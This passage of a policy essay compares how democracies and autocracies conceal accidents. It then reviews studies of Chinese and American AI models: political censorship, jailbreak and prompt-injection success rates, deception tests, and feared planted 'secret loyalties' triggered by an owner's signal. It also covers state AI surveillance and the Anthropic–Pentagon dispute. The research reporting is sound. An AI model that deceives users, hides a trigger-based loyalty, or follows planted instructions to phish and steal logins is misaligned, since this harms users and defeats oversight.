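The lie also convinced some foreign experts. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, told the US Senate in 1989 that the evidence supported the Soviet account. He changed his mind after his team visited the city in 1992 and 1993, mapped where the victims had been, and found that nearly all had been in a narrow strip downwind of the facility. American intelligence agencies had been right about Sverdlovsk, but he had good reason to doubt them because their claim that Soviet allies were using toxins in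 South-East Asia had proved unfounded.

After the accident, the Soviet government moved anthrax production to Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, and developed a strain three times as lethal. It had responded similarly in the 1930s, after a weapons scientist carried plague to Moscow and died there along with two people he had infected. Health officials quickly contained the outbreak, and the government moved the institute to an island. Both times, the leadership reduced the danger to a city but did not reconsider whether to develop the weapons.

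### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

Five days before the leak at Sverdlovsk, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve had stuck open while the instruments indicated that it was closed. The operators didn't realise that cooling water was escaping, and reduced the emergency supply.

Local radio reported trouble at the plant the same morning, but the information was poor. On Thursday someone said the danger was over for people off site, and on Friday someone else said things were "going to hell in a handbasket". Both are quoted in chapter titles of *Three Mile Island* (2004), a history of the accident. More than 100,000 people fled, according to ETHW's *Panic at Three Mile Island*. Investigators later found that the radiation had negligible effects on health, largely because the containment building kept most of it in.

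A presidential commission reported on the Three Mile Island accident within seven months. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* lists the changes that followed. At least two government inspectors now work at each plant, operators get better training, plants hold emergency drills several times a year, and the industry set up its own body to police safety. The NRC is hardly a neutral judge of its own reforms, but no American power reactor has melted down since.

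After the Three Mile Island accident, the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences reportedly said that one like it could happen only in a capitalist country. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, found that the Soviets had not acted on the lessons of Three Mile Island, including the need for better operator training.

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl on April 26, 1986, had a serious design flaw. Operators slow a reactor by lowering control rods that absorb neutrons. At Chernobyl, most of the rods had a length of graphite hanging below them, with water beneath it. When a fully raised rod started to descend, the graphite pushed this water aside. Since graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, an emergency shutdown could briefly speed up the reaction at the bottom of the core. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

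Soviet designers had seen this effect at another plant in 1983 and had not fixed it. According to Aerossurance's *Chernobyl*, nobody had told Chernobyl's managers how hazardous this type of reactor was at low power. The United States had failed in much the same way before its own accident. In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio, and the operators had also cut the emergency water. An engineer at the manufacturer urged the company to alert other plants, but no warning reached Three Mile Island.

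They differed more afterwards. Moscow announced the Chernobyl accident two days later, after instruments at a Swedish power station had picked up the radiation. That August, Soviet scientists gave foreign experts a detailed account that blamed the operators, and the IAEA's advisers found it plausible. Nikolai Steinberg, who had been in charge of restarting the surviving reactors, told Nuclear Engineering International that the safety upgrades suggested this account was false. He took his evidence to the Soviet regulator in 1989, and the IAEA's advisers revised their conclusions in 1992. The Soviet Union had therefore started making its own reactors safer years before it told the truth about them, and engineers elsewhere had to wait to learn what had gone wrong.

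### SARS and COVID-19

SARS, a severe respiratory disease, appeared in southern China in November 2002. Officials announced an outbreak in February but hid many of Beijing's cases until a retired military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, contacted journalists in April 2003. The Communist Party then dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing, and the city's official case count rose about ninefold in a day. By July, strict isolation and quarantine had helped end the epidemic, which killed 774 people worldwide. China also built an electronic system for hospitals to report infections directly to the capital.

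That system did not prevent a similar failure in Wuhan. On December 30, 2019, the doctor Li Wenliang warned colleagues about a new disease, and police reprimanded him four days later. Chinese laboratories had the virus's genome by early January, but a team in Shanghai had to publish it without permission on January 11. The authorities closed the team's laboratory the next day. Officials did not confirm until January 20 that the virus spread between people. Wuhan's mayor later said he had needed authorisation to release information, a clear case of the autocrat's information problem.

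Three days after that confirmation, China locked down Wuhan. Shengjie Lai and colleagues estimated that China would have had 66% fewer cases by the end of February if it had taken its main measures a week earlier, and 95% fewer if it had taken them three weeks earlier.

Democracies had more warning, but many wasted it. Taiwan began checking passengers from Wuhan on December 31, but Italy, Britain and the United States did little for weeks after China's lockdown. In February, President Trump privately told the journalist Bob Woodward that the virus was deadlier than flu, and in March he told him that he liked to play it down. The public did not hear recordings of these conversations until September, but American scientists were free to contradict Trump in the meantime, and they did so.

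China then kept infections very low for almost three years. It dropped its restrictions in December 2022, after rare public protests and as a more contagious variant spread. At the time, only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster dose. The government reported about 83,000 hospital deaths over the next two months. Hong Xiao and colleagues used university obituaries and internet search data to estimate 1.87 million excess deaths, with a range of 0.7 to 4.4 million.

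The central estimate for China is about 130 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with over 300 in the United States from 2020 to 2022. China probably did better overall than the United States, despite its disastrous exit from containment. At the top of the estimate's range, the two would be about equal. New Zealand also kept the virus out at first, but it vaccinated more than 90% of its adults before reopening and had almost no excess deaths. A democracy could therefore contain the virus strictly and then change course in an orderly way.

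### Counting the dead

Comparisons of more countries depend on how researchers count deaths. Narita and Sudo, who also criticize democracy in their work on growth, found that more democratic countries reported more COVID deaths in 2020. They attributed this to weaker and narrower restrictions at the start of the outbreak. But a country that rarely tests people will report few COVID deaths.

Excess mortality avoids this problem because it counts all deaths above the number expected in a normal year. If 100,000 more people than usual die in each of two countries, but one attributes 90,000 of these deaths to COVID and the other only 20,000, the second will appear more than four times as successful when judged by reported COVID deaths, even though excess mortality is the same in both.

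Measuring excess deaths instead of reported deaths changes the result. In 2022, Eric Neumayer and Thomas Plümper found that the gap between reported and excess deaths was larger in autocracies, and Vageesh Jain and colleagues found lower excess mortality in more democratic countries.

This measure still requires governments to record deaths and publish the figures. More than 80 of the World Health Organization's 194 members had no usable data for 2020 and 2021, so the organization estimated their deaths with a model. Studies that leave such countries out may exclude the autocracies with the most to hide, as well as very poor countries that cannot count their deaths. Rich democracies also have older populations, and COVID is deadliest for old people. The statistics are good evidence that autocracies undercounted deaths more than democracies did, but weaker evidence that more of their people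 died.

### Concealment, speed and correction

The table also includes two accidents from the autumn of 1957, both at sites that made plutonium for bombs. A tank of nuclear waste exploded near Kyshtym in the Soviet Union, and less than two weeks later a reactor caught fire at Windscale in England.

| Event | Delay before a credible public report | Delay before the government admitted the main facts |
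|---|---|---|
| Kyshtym, Soviet Union, 1957 | 19 years | About 32 years |
| Windscale, Britain, 1957 | 1 day | 30 years for the full inquiry report |
| Three Mile Island, United States, 1979 | Hours | Days |
| Sverdlovsk, Soviet Union, 1979 | 6–10 months | 13 years |
| Chernobyl, Soviet Union, 1986 | 2 days | About 5 years for the design flaw |
| SARS, China, 2002 | 3 months | 5 months |
| COVID-19, China, 2019 | About 3 weeks | About 6 weeks |

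The democracies told the public much sooner that something was wrong, but they didn't always tell the whole truth. After the Windscale fire, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan suppressed the inquiry's report because he thought it would endanger nuclear cooperation with the United States. Secrecy about weapons lengthened the delay in both Britain and the Soviet Union, so it accounts for part of the difference between Sverdlovsk and Three Mile Island.

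Autocracies hid accidents for longest when the damage stayed inside their borders, as with the Soviet anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk. When radiation from Chernobyl reached Sweden, the Soviet government had to acknowledge the accident within days. China could no longer hide the SARS epidemic once there were patients in Hong Kong and Vietnam.

Autocracies acted fast once their leaders decided to. The Soviet Union emptied the town next to Chernobyl in an afternoon, and China confined 11 million people in Wuhan overnight. Autocracies could also correct technical faults, as the Soviet Union did with its reactors. They were much worse at giving up policies their leaders were committed to, such as biological weapons or zero COVID.

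### How famous cases can mislead

These events are famous because they went badly or because someone exposed them. Leaving out autocracies that ran their reactors safely for decades makes autocracies look worse than they are, while leaving out accidents they successfully concealed makes them look better. In 1958 the Soviet Union also proposed the worldwide campaign to eradicate smallpox, and it supplied much of the vaccine, but people seldom mention this when they discuss how autocracies handle biology.

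Other examples would have made democracies look worse. A parliamentary inquiry in Japan called the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident man-made and blamed collusion between the plant's operator, the regulator and the government. The public learned only in 2016 that the operator's president had told staff not to use the word "meltdown".

The autocratic cases also come from only two countries, both ruled by communist parties. Gavin (2019), in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, warns that good historians embrace context and accept that some things cannot be generalised, which frustrates people who want policy lessons. These cases are more useful for showing how concealment works than for estimating how common it is under each type of regime.

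### Which cases AI resembles

A country with a large lead in AI would be in something like America's position in 1945, but with fewer practical reasons for restraint. Truman had few bombs and needed foreign bases, and an attack would have killed millions of people. A leader who could disable a rival's weapons by hacking might face none of these obstacles, so restraint would depend more on the leader's scruples and on domestic checks.

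AI resembles biological weapons in that the same laboratory can do civilian and military work, and a treaty without inspections would be easy to break. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but not what the models inside it are for. An AI failure inside a security ministry might stay hidden for years, as the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak did. A system that spread across the internet would be harder to hide, as SARS was, and the damage from a week's delay could grow just as quickly.

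The closest parallel between AI and reactors is that warnings may not reach the operators. Developers may see a model misbehave in tests while the people who use it know nothing about it, just as engineers saw the valve stick and the control rods malfunction. A free press and public inquiries give democracies a real advantage in learning from accidents. But if the first serious loss of control were irreversible, only earlier warnings would matter, and the American system failed to pass one on in 1977.

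## Tests of AI models built in the United States and China

Anyone can test today's AI models, whereas historians had to wait decades for documents about nuclear and biological weapons. If a regime affects the models that companies build under it, researchers should see the effect when they give Chinese and American models the same requests. They do see it when the requests concern Chinese politics. Chinese models have also been much easier to misuse, though that may have little to do with the regime. The few comparisons of deception have not found American models to be less deceptive.

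### What models refuse to say about China

Chinese law gives developers a direct reason to restrict their models. Since August 2023, rules enforced by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, have required generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and have banned content that undermines national unity or harms the nation's image. Companies must register their services before opening them to the public, and by November 2025 they had registered 611, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

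In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, a peer-reviewed study published in 2026, Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. Many were about protests, dissidents or subjects whose Wikipedia pages China had blocked. They asked most models each question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%, while no American model refused more than 3%.

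One Chinese model falsely described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. DeepSeek's answers were completely wrong about 22% of the time, compared with 6–10% for OpenAI's models. But two other Chinese models, BaiChuan and ChatGLM, were completely wrong about 8% of the time, so Chinese models were not consistently less accurate.

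In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether Chinese models are more cautious about politics in general by changing the place names in otherwise identical requests. They wrote 72 lawful, non-violent requests about subjects such as pensions and the minimum wage. Half asked for help expressing a view, and half for help organising something, such as a petition or a strike. Half supported the government and half opposed it. Each request had three versions, set in Chinese, foreign or invented cities. The table shows how often models refused the requests in English.

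| Models | Chinese cities | Foreign cities | Invented cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6 | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for example, offered a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it refused and recommended official channels.

The Chinese models also refused more often to help organise support for the government (54%) than to help express opposition to it (42%). Earlier research found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors often tolerate criticism but delete posts that could bring people together. Neither general caution nor a simple rule against criticising the party would produce this pattern, so it is the best evidence that the regime's own priorities have influenced the models.

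When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap in refusal rates between Chinese and foreign settings was about 20 percentage points, compared with 62 in English. One reason is that the models more often evaded requests without openly refusing them, doing so in 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. Counting evasions as refusals widens the gap in Chinese, but it remains smaller than the gap in English. The paper is a preprint from September 2026. AI models did most of the scoring, though they agreed closely with human coders on a sample of 480 answers.

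### Content that appears in the reasoning but not in the answer

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and users can read it. In February and March 2025, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara asked R1 in Mandarin to comment on 646 topics that Chinese censors had suppressed elsewhere (*Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, 2025). For 12 topics (1.9%), they got an error message or a blank reply. For another 72 (11.1%), the reasoning contained words from the topic but the answer contained none of them. Neither happened with 20 comparison topics unrelated to China.

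They also gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated V3's answer as the one R1 should have given. On specific events, R1's own answers often left out words that V3 had used, such as "transparency" and "fact". On broader themes, its answers more often used words common in the party newspaper *People's Daily*, such as "innovation". This last finding is weak, because many people write about innovation for reasons other than propaganda.

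The two studies counted different things, so R1's 1.9% can't be compared directly with the 36% that Pan and Xu found for DeepSeek. Pan and Xu counted polite apologies as refusals. Qiu and colleagues counted only errors and blank replies, so an apology that followed relevant reasoning would probably have been among their 72 cases. The studies also covered different topics. A model's "censorship rate" therefore means very little without the questions and the scoring rule.

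*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) examined a smaller version of R1, which DeepSeek made by further training Meta's Llama. When this model refused to answer, its reasoning often ended as soon as it began. This also happened before some longer answers that followed official party positions, and before short, harmless ones. Llama is an American model, so the censorship must have come from DeepSeek's training.

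### State media and slant in American models

An autocracy can also influence models that it does not regulate. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) searched a large public collection of training text for articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 1.6% of the Chinese-language documents shared long passages with such articles. These documents outnumbered those from Chinese Wikipedia 41 to 1. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would not remove most of them.

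Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers by giving Llama 2, an American open-weight model, extra training on Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. Ordinary Chinese web pages and other state-controlled news on the same subjects had weaker effects. The 80% figure doesn't measure how much more favourable the answers were. Llama 2's original training included little Chinese, so the same articles might affect a larger model less.

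Companies do not publish the training data of commercial models, but several of these models could complete distinctive phrases from state media 3% to almost 10% of the time. Commercial models also described China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. Among 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their language, models responding in the local language were more favourable to the government in countries with less free media. This is a correlation, and these countries also differ from the others in many other ways.

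American models therefore reflect some of the CCP's influence even though Chinese law doesn't apply to their developers. An American lead in AI would not remove that influence. A Chinese speaker in Malaysia, for example, might get a more flattering description of the Chinese government from an American chatbot than an English speaker would.

American companies also introduce slants into their models. Waight and colleagues note that xAI admitted a change to its chatbot Grok had steered it towards a particular political topic, and that Google suspended Gemini's generation of images of people after it produced historically inaccurate ones. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models in six languages about political figures. They found refusals or selective omissions in models from all three groups, mostly suited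 to the developer's home audience.

The OECD's AI-written summary *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics* (2026) describes research in which American models often refused to criticise leaders such as Xi but readily criticised the leaders of democracies. The American models that Liu and colleagues tested also refused some requests about China. Nearly all were requests to organise something, which could get a user in China arrested. The experiment cannot show whether the refusals reflect concern for the user or deference to Beijing.

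The main difference is whether a company or the government decides how a model is slanted. If Google slants its model, users can switch to a competitor with a different slant. The rules of the Cyberspace Administration of China apply to every company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public. Competition helps much less with a slant that all the American models have picked up from the same web pages.

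### Resistance to misuse

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak (a way of getting around a model's safeguards). The American models complied with 8%.

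CAISI also tested whether agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, would follow instructions planted by an attacker. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to do so as those built on the best American models. In simulations, they sent phishing emails and stole login details.

Earlier that year, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had tried 50 jailbreak prompts on the original R1. Fortune (2025) reported that all 50 worked, compared with 26% on OpenAI's o1-preview.

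CAISI has a stake in the results. The Trump administration's AI plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates". But biased scoring is unlikely to explain an effect this large, and anyone can download the DeepSeek models and check the results.

The comparison may still have favoured the American models. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran downloaded models on its own computers instead of using the developers' services. GPT-5 and Opus 4 are available only from their developers, who can add filters around the model. If those filters were on, they account for part of the gap. That wouldn't matter to a criminal choosing between the two, but it matters for judging how carefully DeepSeek trained its model.

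Newer evidence from Liu and colleagues covers only political misuse. They gave models 144 requests for help with authoritarian acts and automatically reworded those that a model refused. After rewording, the Chinese models complied with 74.5% of the requests they had first refused in English. Claude and Gemini were the only models that both refused often and held up well against rewording, so American developers' models also differ from one another. Liu and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

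### Does censorship make models better at deceiving?

If developers reward a model for giving false accounts of history, it might become better at lying in general, and might use that skill if it ever pursued goals of its own. Censorship would then increase the risk of losing control of AI, which would be a serious argument against letting a censoring state lead.

The evidence so far does not support it. In one comparison of open-weight models, the Chinese model GLM-5 had the lowest deception rate, 14.5%. The only American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, had rates of 47% and 59%. Other tests have suggested that Chinese models lie more. These tests measure how often a model deceives, not how well. In LieCraft, a hidden-role game that tests skill at deception, Claude 3.7 deceived best, followed by GPT-4o, and all the Chinese models did worse.

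None of this refutes the hypothesis. The models in the LieCraft test are old, and more capable models may deceive better however they were trained. A fairer test would be to train one of two identical copies of a model to censor, then compare how the two behave on tasks unrelated to politics.

The kind of censorship developers teach also matters. A model that responds "I can't discuss that" is withholding information openly, much as American models do when someone asks how to make a nerve agent. A false biography of a dissident is closer to a lie, although a model that has little information about him might produce one by mistake. R1's omissions are closer still, because its reasoning contains what its answer leaves out. But users can read that reasoning, so the omitted information is not well hidden.

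### Law, resources, open release and training data

The evidence that Chinese law causes political refusals is strong but circumstantial. Pan and Xu found that the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions. ChatGLM, the one Chinese model released before the 2023 rules took effect, refused far less often than the others, but it is only a single model and has academic origins. If training data were the main cause, Chinese models should have refused much less in English than in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. Pan and Xu do not claim to have shown causation.

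A shortage of staff or computing power cannot explain why a model helps with a petition in Lyon but not in Wuhan, though it could easily explain weak protection against jailbreaks. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* that R1 was more prone to harmful output than V3, which DeepSeek had built from the same base model. Both models came from one company under the same laws, so the difference probably came from how DeepSeek trained R1.

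The law might contribute indirectly. Pan and Xu cite a report from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, that CAC inspectors focus heavily on answers to politically sensitive questions. A company preparing for such an inspection would concentrate on those answers, and might put less effort into blocking requests to write malware. Nobody has measured how much this matters.

Open release makes misuse easier because users can run a model without the developer's filters, but it does not necessarily make the model itself more likely to comply with harmful requests. One of the four American models CAISI tested, gpt-oss, is open-weight, and the four together complied with only 8% of such requests.

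We would learn more about regime types by testing models from the United Arab Emirates, or from democracies whose companies lag as far behind as China's, than by comparing DeepSeek with GPT again.

### How easily these traits come out

The American start-up Perplexity removed R1's censorship by retraining the Chinese model rather than building a new one. R1 evidently still held much of the suppressed information, because it appeared in the model's reasoning. Refusals are therefore a fairly shallow trait, which DeepSeek could also add to an American model.

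A slant that comes from millions of training documents is probably harder to remove. Retraining can teach a model to answer questions about the 1989 Tiananmen massacre, but the people doing it have to know which subjects to cover. Few people would have thought to check travel advice about the Great Wall, but Pan and Xu found that DeepSeek would not give it for one section, possibly because of nearby inscriptions praising Mao.

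The same shallowness makes safety training easy to remove. Anyone who can retrain an open-weight model to discuss Tiananmen can also retrain it to help with cyberattacks, whichever country it came from. Users of a closed model can do neither, so the censorship in a closed Chinese model would last as long as its developer wanted.

### What chatbots can tell us about a state's own AI

These tests show that a government can get many private companies to build its political priorities into general-purpose software. This could matter more as people rely on AI for everyday work. A model that refuses to draft, translate or schedule anything for a petition can stop it from getting started, whereas a censor deletes a post after someone has written it. For now, this mostly affects people concerned with China. The Chinese models that Liu and colleagues tested helped with most requests set outside China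 but refused about a quarter of them, while the American models refused none.

The tests are much weaker evidence about AI that a government would use itself. The registration rules cover services for the public, so a security ministry could run an uncensored model. It would have good reason to, because a model that refused to discuss protests would be useless for predicting them. Evasive answers from a public chatbot therefore do not show that China's leaders will get evasive advice from their own systems.

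The tests also do not show that Beijing could make an AI system reliably loyal. If simply rewording requests defeats three-quarters of a model's refusals, its developer does not control it well enough to trust it with weapons. American developers have the same problem to a lesser degree. A state that solved this problem would have a far more dangerous tool than any chatbot in these studies.

Auditors can find censorship because they know roughly what to ask about. But Forethought fears that a company head or a ruler might plant a secret loyalty in a model, and such a model could answer all 145 of Pan and Xu's questions correctly and change its behaviour only when its owner gave the signal.

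## How governments already use AI for surveillance, repression and war

Outsiders almost never get to test the AI that police forces and armies use. They learn about it mostly from leaked files, procurement records, lawsuits and company announcements. To compare countries fairly, we can ask the same questions about each system: whom the state uses it against, what law allows it, and what its targets can do about it.

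### Xinjiang and online censorship

Since about 2017, police in Xinjiang, the north-western region of China where most Uyghurs live, have used a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. It combines data from cameras, checkpoints, phone searches and home visits, and flags people for officials to investigate. Human Rights Watch analysed the app officials use with it and reported in 2019 that the app directed them to people who used too much electricity, avoided their neighbours or stopped using their front door.

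According to a leaked bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them (64%) to "education and training" camps and put another 706 in criminal detention. The regional government changed its law to authorise the camps in October 2018, long after it had started filling them. People in the camps had no trial and no effective way to appeal. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity. China says that the camps taught job skills and prevented terrorism, and that everyone had left by the end of 2019.

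Much of the platform was a database with fairly simple rules rather than advanced AI, and huge numbers of officials supplied the data by visiting homes and searching phones. Because the system relied on so many willing enforcers, Xinjiang doesn't show what a state could do without them. Chinese police have used more sophisticated software elsewhere. The *New York Times* reported in 2019 that police in the central city of Sanmenxia had used such software 500,000 times in a month to check whether people on camera were Uyghur.

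Censors are adopting language models too. In 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked set of 133,000 examples for training a model to find sensitive posts, including complaints about rural poverty and corrupt police. Unlike a keyword filter, a language model can recognise a complaint that contains no banned words. Nobody has established which agency the system was for or whether it was in use.

### Does facial recognition prevent protest?

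Beraja, Kao and colleagues' *AI-tocracy* (2023) provides the best statistical evidence on AI and repression. They collected news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, along with about 3 million government contracts. They then identified 7,837 facial recognition companies and their contracts with police and other security agencies. In one contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

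When unrest in a prefecture (an area roughly the size of a large county) rose by one standard deviation, or roughly 18 incidents, its security agencies awarded about 0.7 more facial recognition contracts in the next quarter, compared with an average of 1.7. That is a rise of about 0.2 standard deviations. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, so the agencies seem to have been responding to it.

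A local economic boom or some other factor might still have caused both the protests and the police purchases. Beraja and his coauthors therefore used the weather to estimate the effect of protests. Suppose people are protesting in several cities on the same day, but a storm keeps them at home in one. The storm is unrelated to the police's plans, so if the police there later buy less facial recognition than in the other cities, the difference is probably due to the protests. This method gave a larger estimated effect, 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

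It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduce unrest, because the police buy most where they expect it. The study tests whether good weather, which usually leads to more unrest, has less effect where the police already own more facial recognition. Where their stock was one standard deviation larger, the effect was a quarter smaller (for example, about six extra incidents instead of eight). Where they also owned more cameras, the effect was about half as large, though cameras alone made no difference. AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools made no difference either, which suggests that the result isn't simply due to better-run places having both more AI and less unrest.

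The estimate is imprecise and only marginally significant in two of its four versions. It also relies on news reports, although Beraja and colleagues argue that Chinese censors have generally tolerated reports of local unrest. Facial recognition did not prevent the protests of late 2022, which took place in some of the world's most closely watched cities. The police hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and more of their recruits had desk jobs. This is an early, modest sign that AI can reduce a ruler's dependence on human enforcers.

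The contracts also helped the companies. Within two years of winning its first security contract in a place with recent unrest, a firm had released about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. Some were for commercial customers, and the firm became three times as likely to start exporting. One likely reason is that the police gave firms data, such as street camera footage, that they could use to train other products. Beraja and his coauthors found no sign that other AI firms lost out.

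Repression can therefore help an autocracy compete in some kinds of AI. But the study covers only one country, and a count of software releases is a poor measure of their quality. Street footage is also much less useful for training the language models at the centre of today's competition. The study notes that American military research produced the internet, so a democracy's security spending can help its companies too.

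### Who buys surveillance technology

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), the same economists, Beraja, Kao and colleagues, found 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. They call a country a mature democracy if it scores at least 7 on Polity, an index of regime types, and group weak democracies with autocracies.

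China's deals were almost equally split between mature democracies and the other group, while American deals were mostly with mature democracies. The average country in each group signed this many deals:

| Importing country | Deals with China | Deals with the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Mature democracy | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Weak democracy or autocracy | 2.2 | 0.8 |

The study compares exports of surveillance AI with exports of other advanced technologies, such as robotics and genomics, because China might trade more with autocracies in general. Relative to those technologies, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to a weak democracy or autocracy than to a mature democracy. American exports had no such bias. Weak democracies and autocracies also bought more surveillance AI from China in years of unrest, while mature democracies did not.

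These purchases coincided with less fair elections and other signs of political decline, so Beraja and his coauthors suggest that China may be exporting its surveillance state. Sceptics reply that a government which buys cameras during protests already wants to repress people, and might have done so without the cameras. In 2020, the political scientist Sheena Greitens said that one of the most important open questions was whether surveillance AI increases repression at all. In the trade study, elections did not get less fair in mature democracies that bought the same Chinese technology. This partly supports the sceptics and suggests that the buyer's institutions matter more than the seller's.

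That counts against the claim that the leading country's political system spreads with its products. But exports could still do harm. If facial recognition reduces protest elsewhere, as it seems to in China, selling it to an insecure autocrat helps him stay in power even if he was already repressive. The data don't cover how buyers used what they bought, and the value is known for only about 5% of deals.

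Democracies also sell tools of repression. Israel licensed the sale of Pegasus, spyware that takes over a phone, to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents. Pegasus is not an AI system, but Israel's approval shows that a democratic government may allow such sales when the victims are foreigners.

### Police, immigration and intelligence in democracies

In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams in front of his young daughters because facial-recognition software had wrongly matched his driving-licence photo to a shoplifter. He sued, and in 2024 the city paid him $300,000 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest people based on a match alone. British judges ruled in 2020 that South Wales Police had unlawfully scanned faces in crowds, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for. The force later resumed scanning under new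 rules.

Immigrants have less protection. US immigration officers can use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people in the street and search government databases for their faces. The news site 404 Media revealed the app in 2025. According to a document it later obtained, people cannot refuse a scan, and the government keeps the photos for 15 years, even those of citizens.

The US government has also used AI to look for political opinions. In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department was using it to search foreign students' social media for apparent support for Hamas. That September a federal judge ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by trying to deport non-citizens for pro-Palestinian views, but he did not rule on the software. By then the government had locked up some students for weeks or months.

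American intelligence agencies can also buy location data and similar records from commercial brokers, often without a warrant. These records reveal a lot about people's lives, but analysts never had time to study them all. AI could do so cheaply, so a practice that was tolerable when analysis was laborious could become mass surveillance without any change in the law.

### AI targeting in war

People in a war zone have practically no remedy against a foreign army that targets them by mistake. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted intelligence officers who said that an AI system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. They said the army knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time, which would mean it wrongly marked up to about 3,700 people. They also said that officers often spent only about 20 seconds checking a target. The Israeli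 army denied using AI to identify terrorists and said that analysts examined each target independently.

The United States has used software from its Project Maven to help choose targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. An American official told Bloomberg in 2024 that people checked the software's suggestions at every step. China hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so we can't compare its wartime conduct with America's.

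### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

A lawsuit has produced the most detailed public record of what the US government wants from AI companies. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic let them use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out cyberattacks, but its terms always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, though not of foreigners. These limits were only contractual, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the military used the model.

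In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It said existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without human control.

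On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it didn't, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps declare it essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without limits. On February 27, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company.

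Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a chance to respond first. She did not believe officials feared sabotage, since they had kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a threat. Her ruling left the department free to choose another supplier.

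The federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) was more sympathetic to the government. In April it refused to suspend the ban, citing "an active military conflict", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On September 25 it upheld the ban by two votes to one. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the law in Lin's case concerns sabotage by "an adversary", while the law in the D.C. Circuit case also covers "any person" who manipulates a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive.

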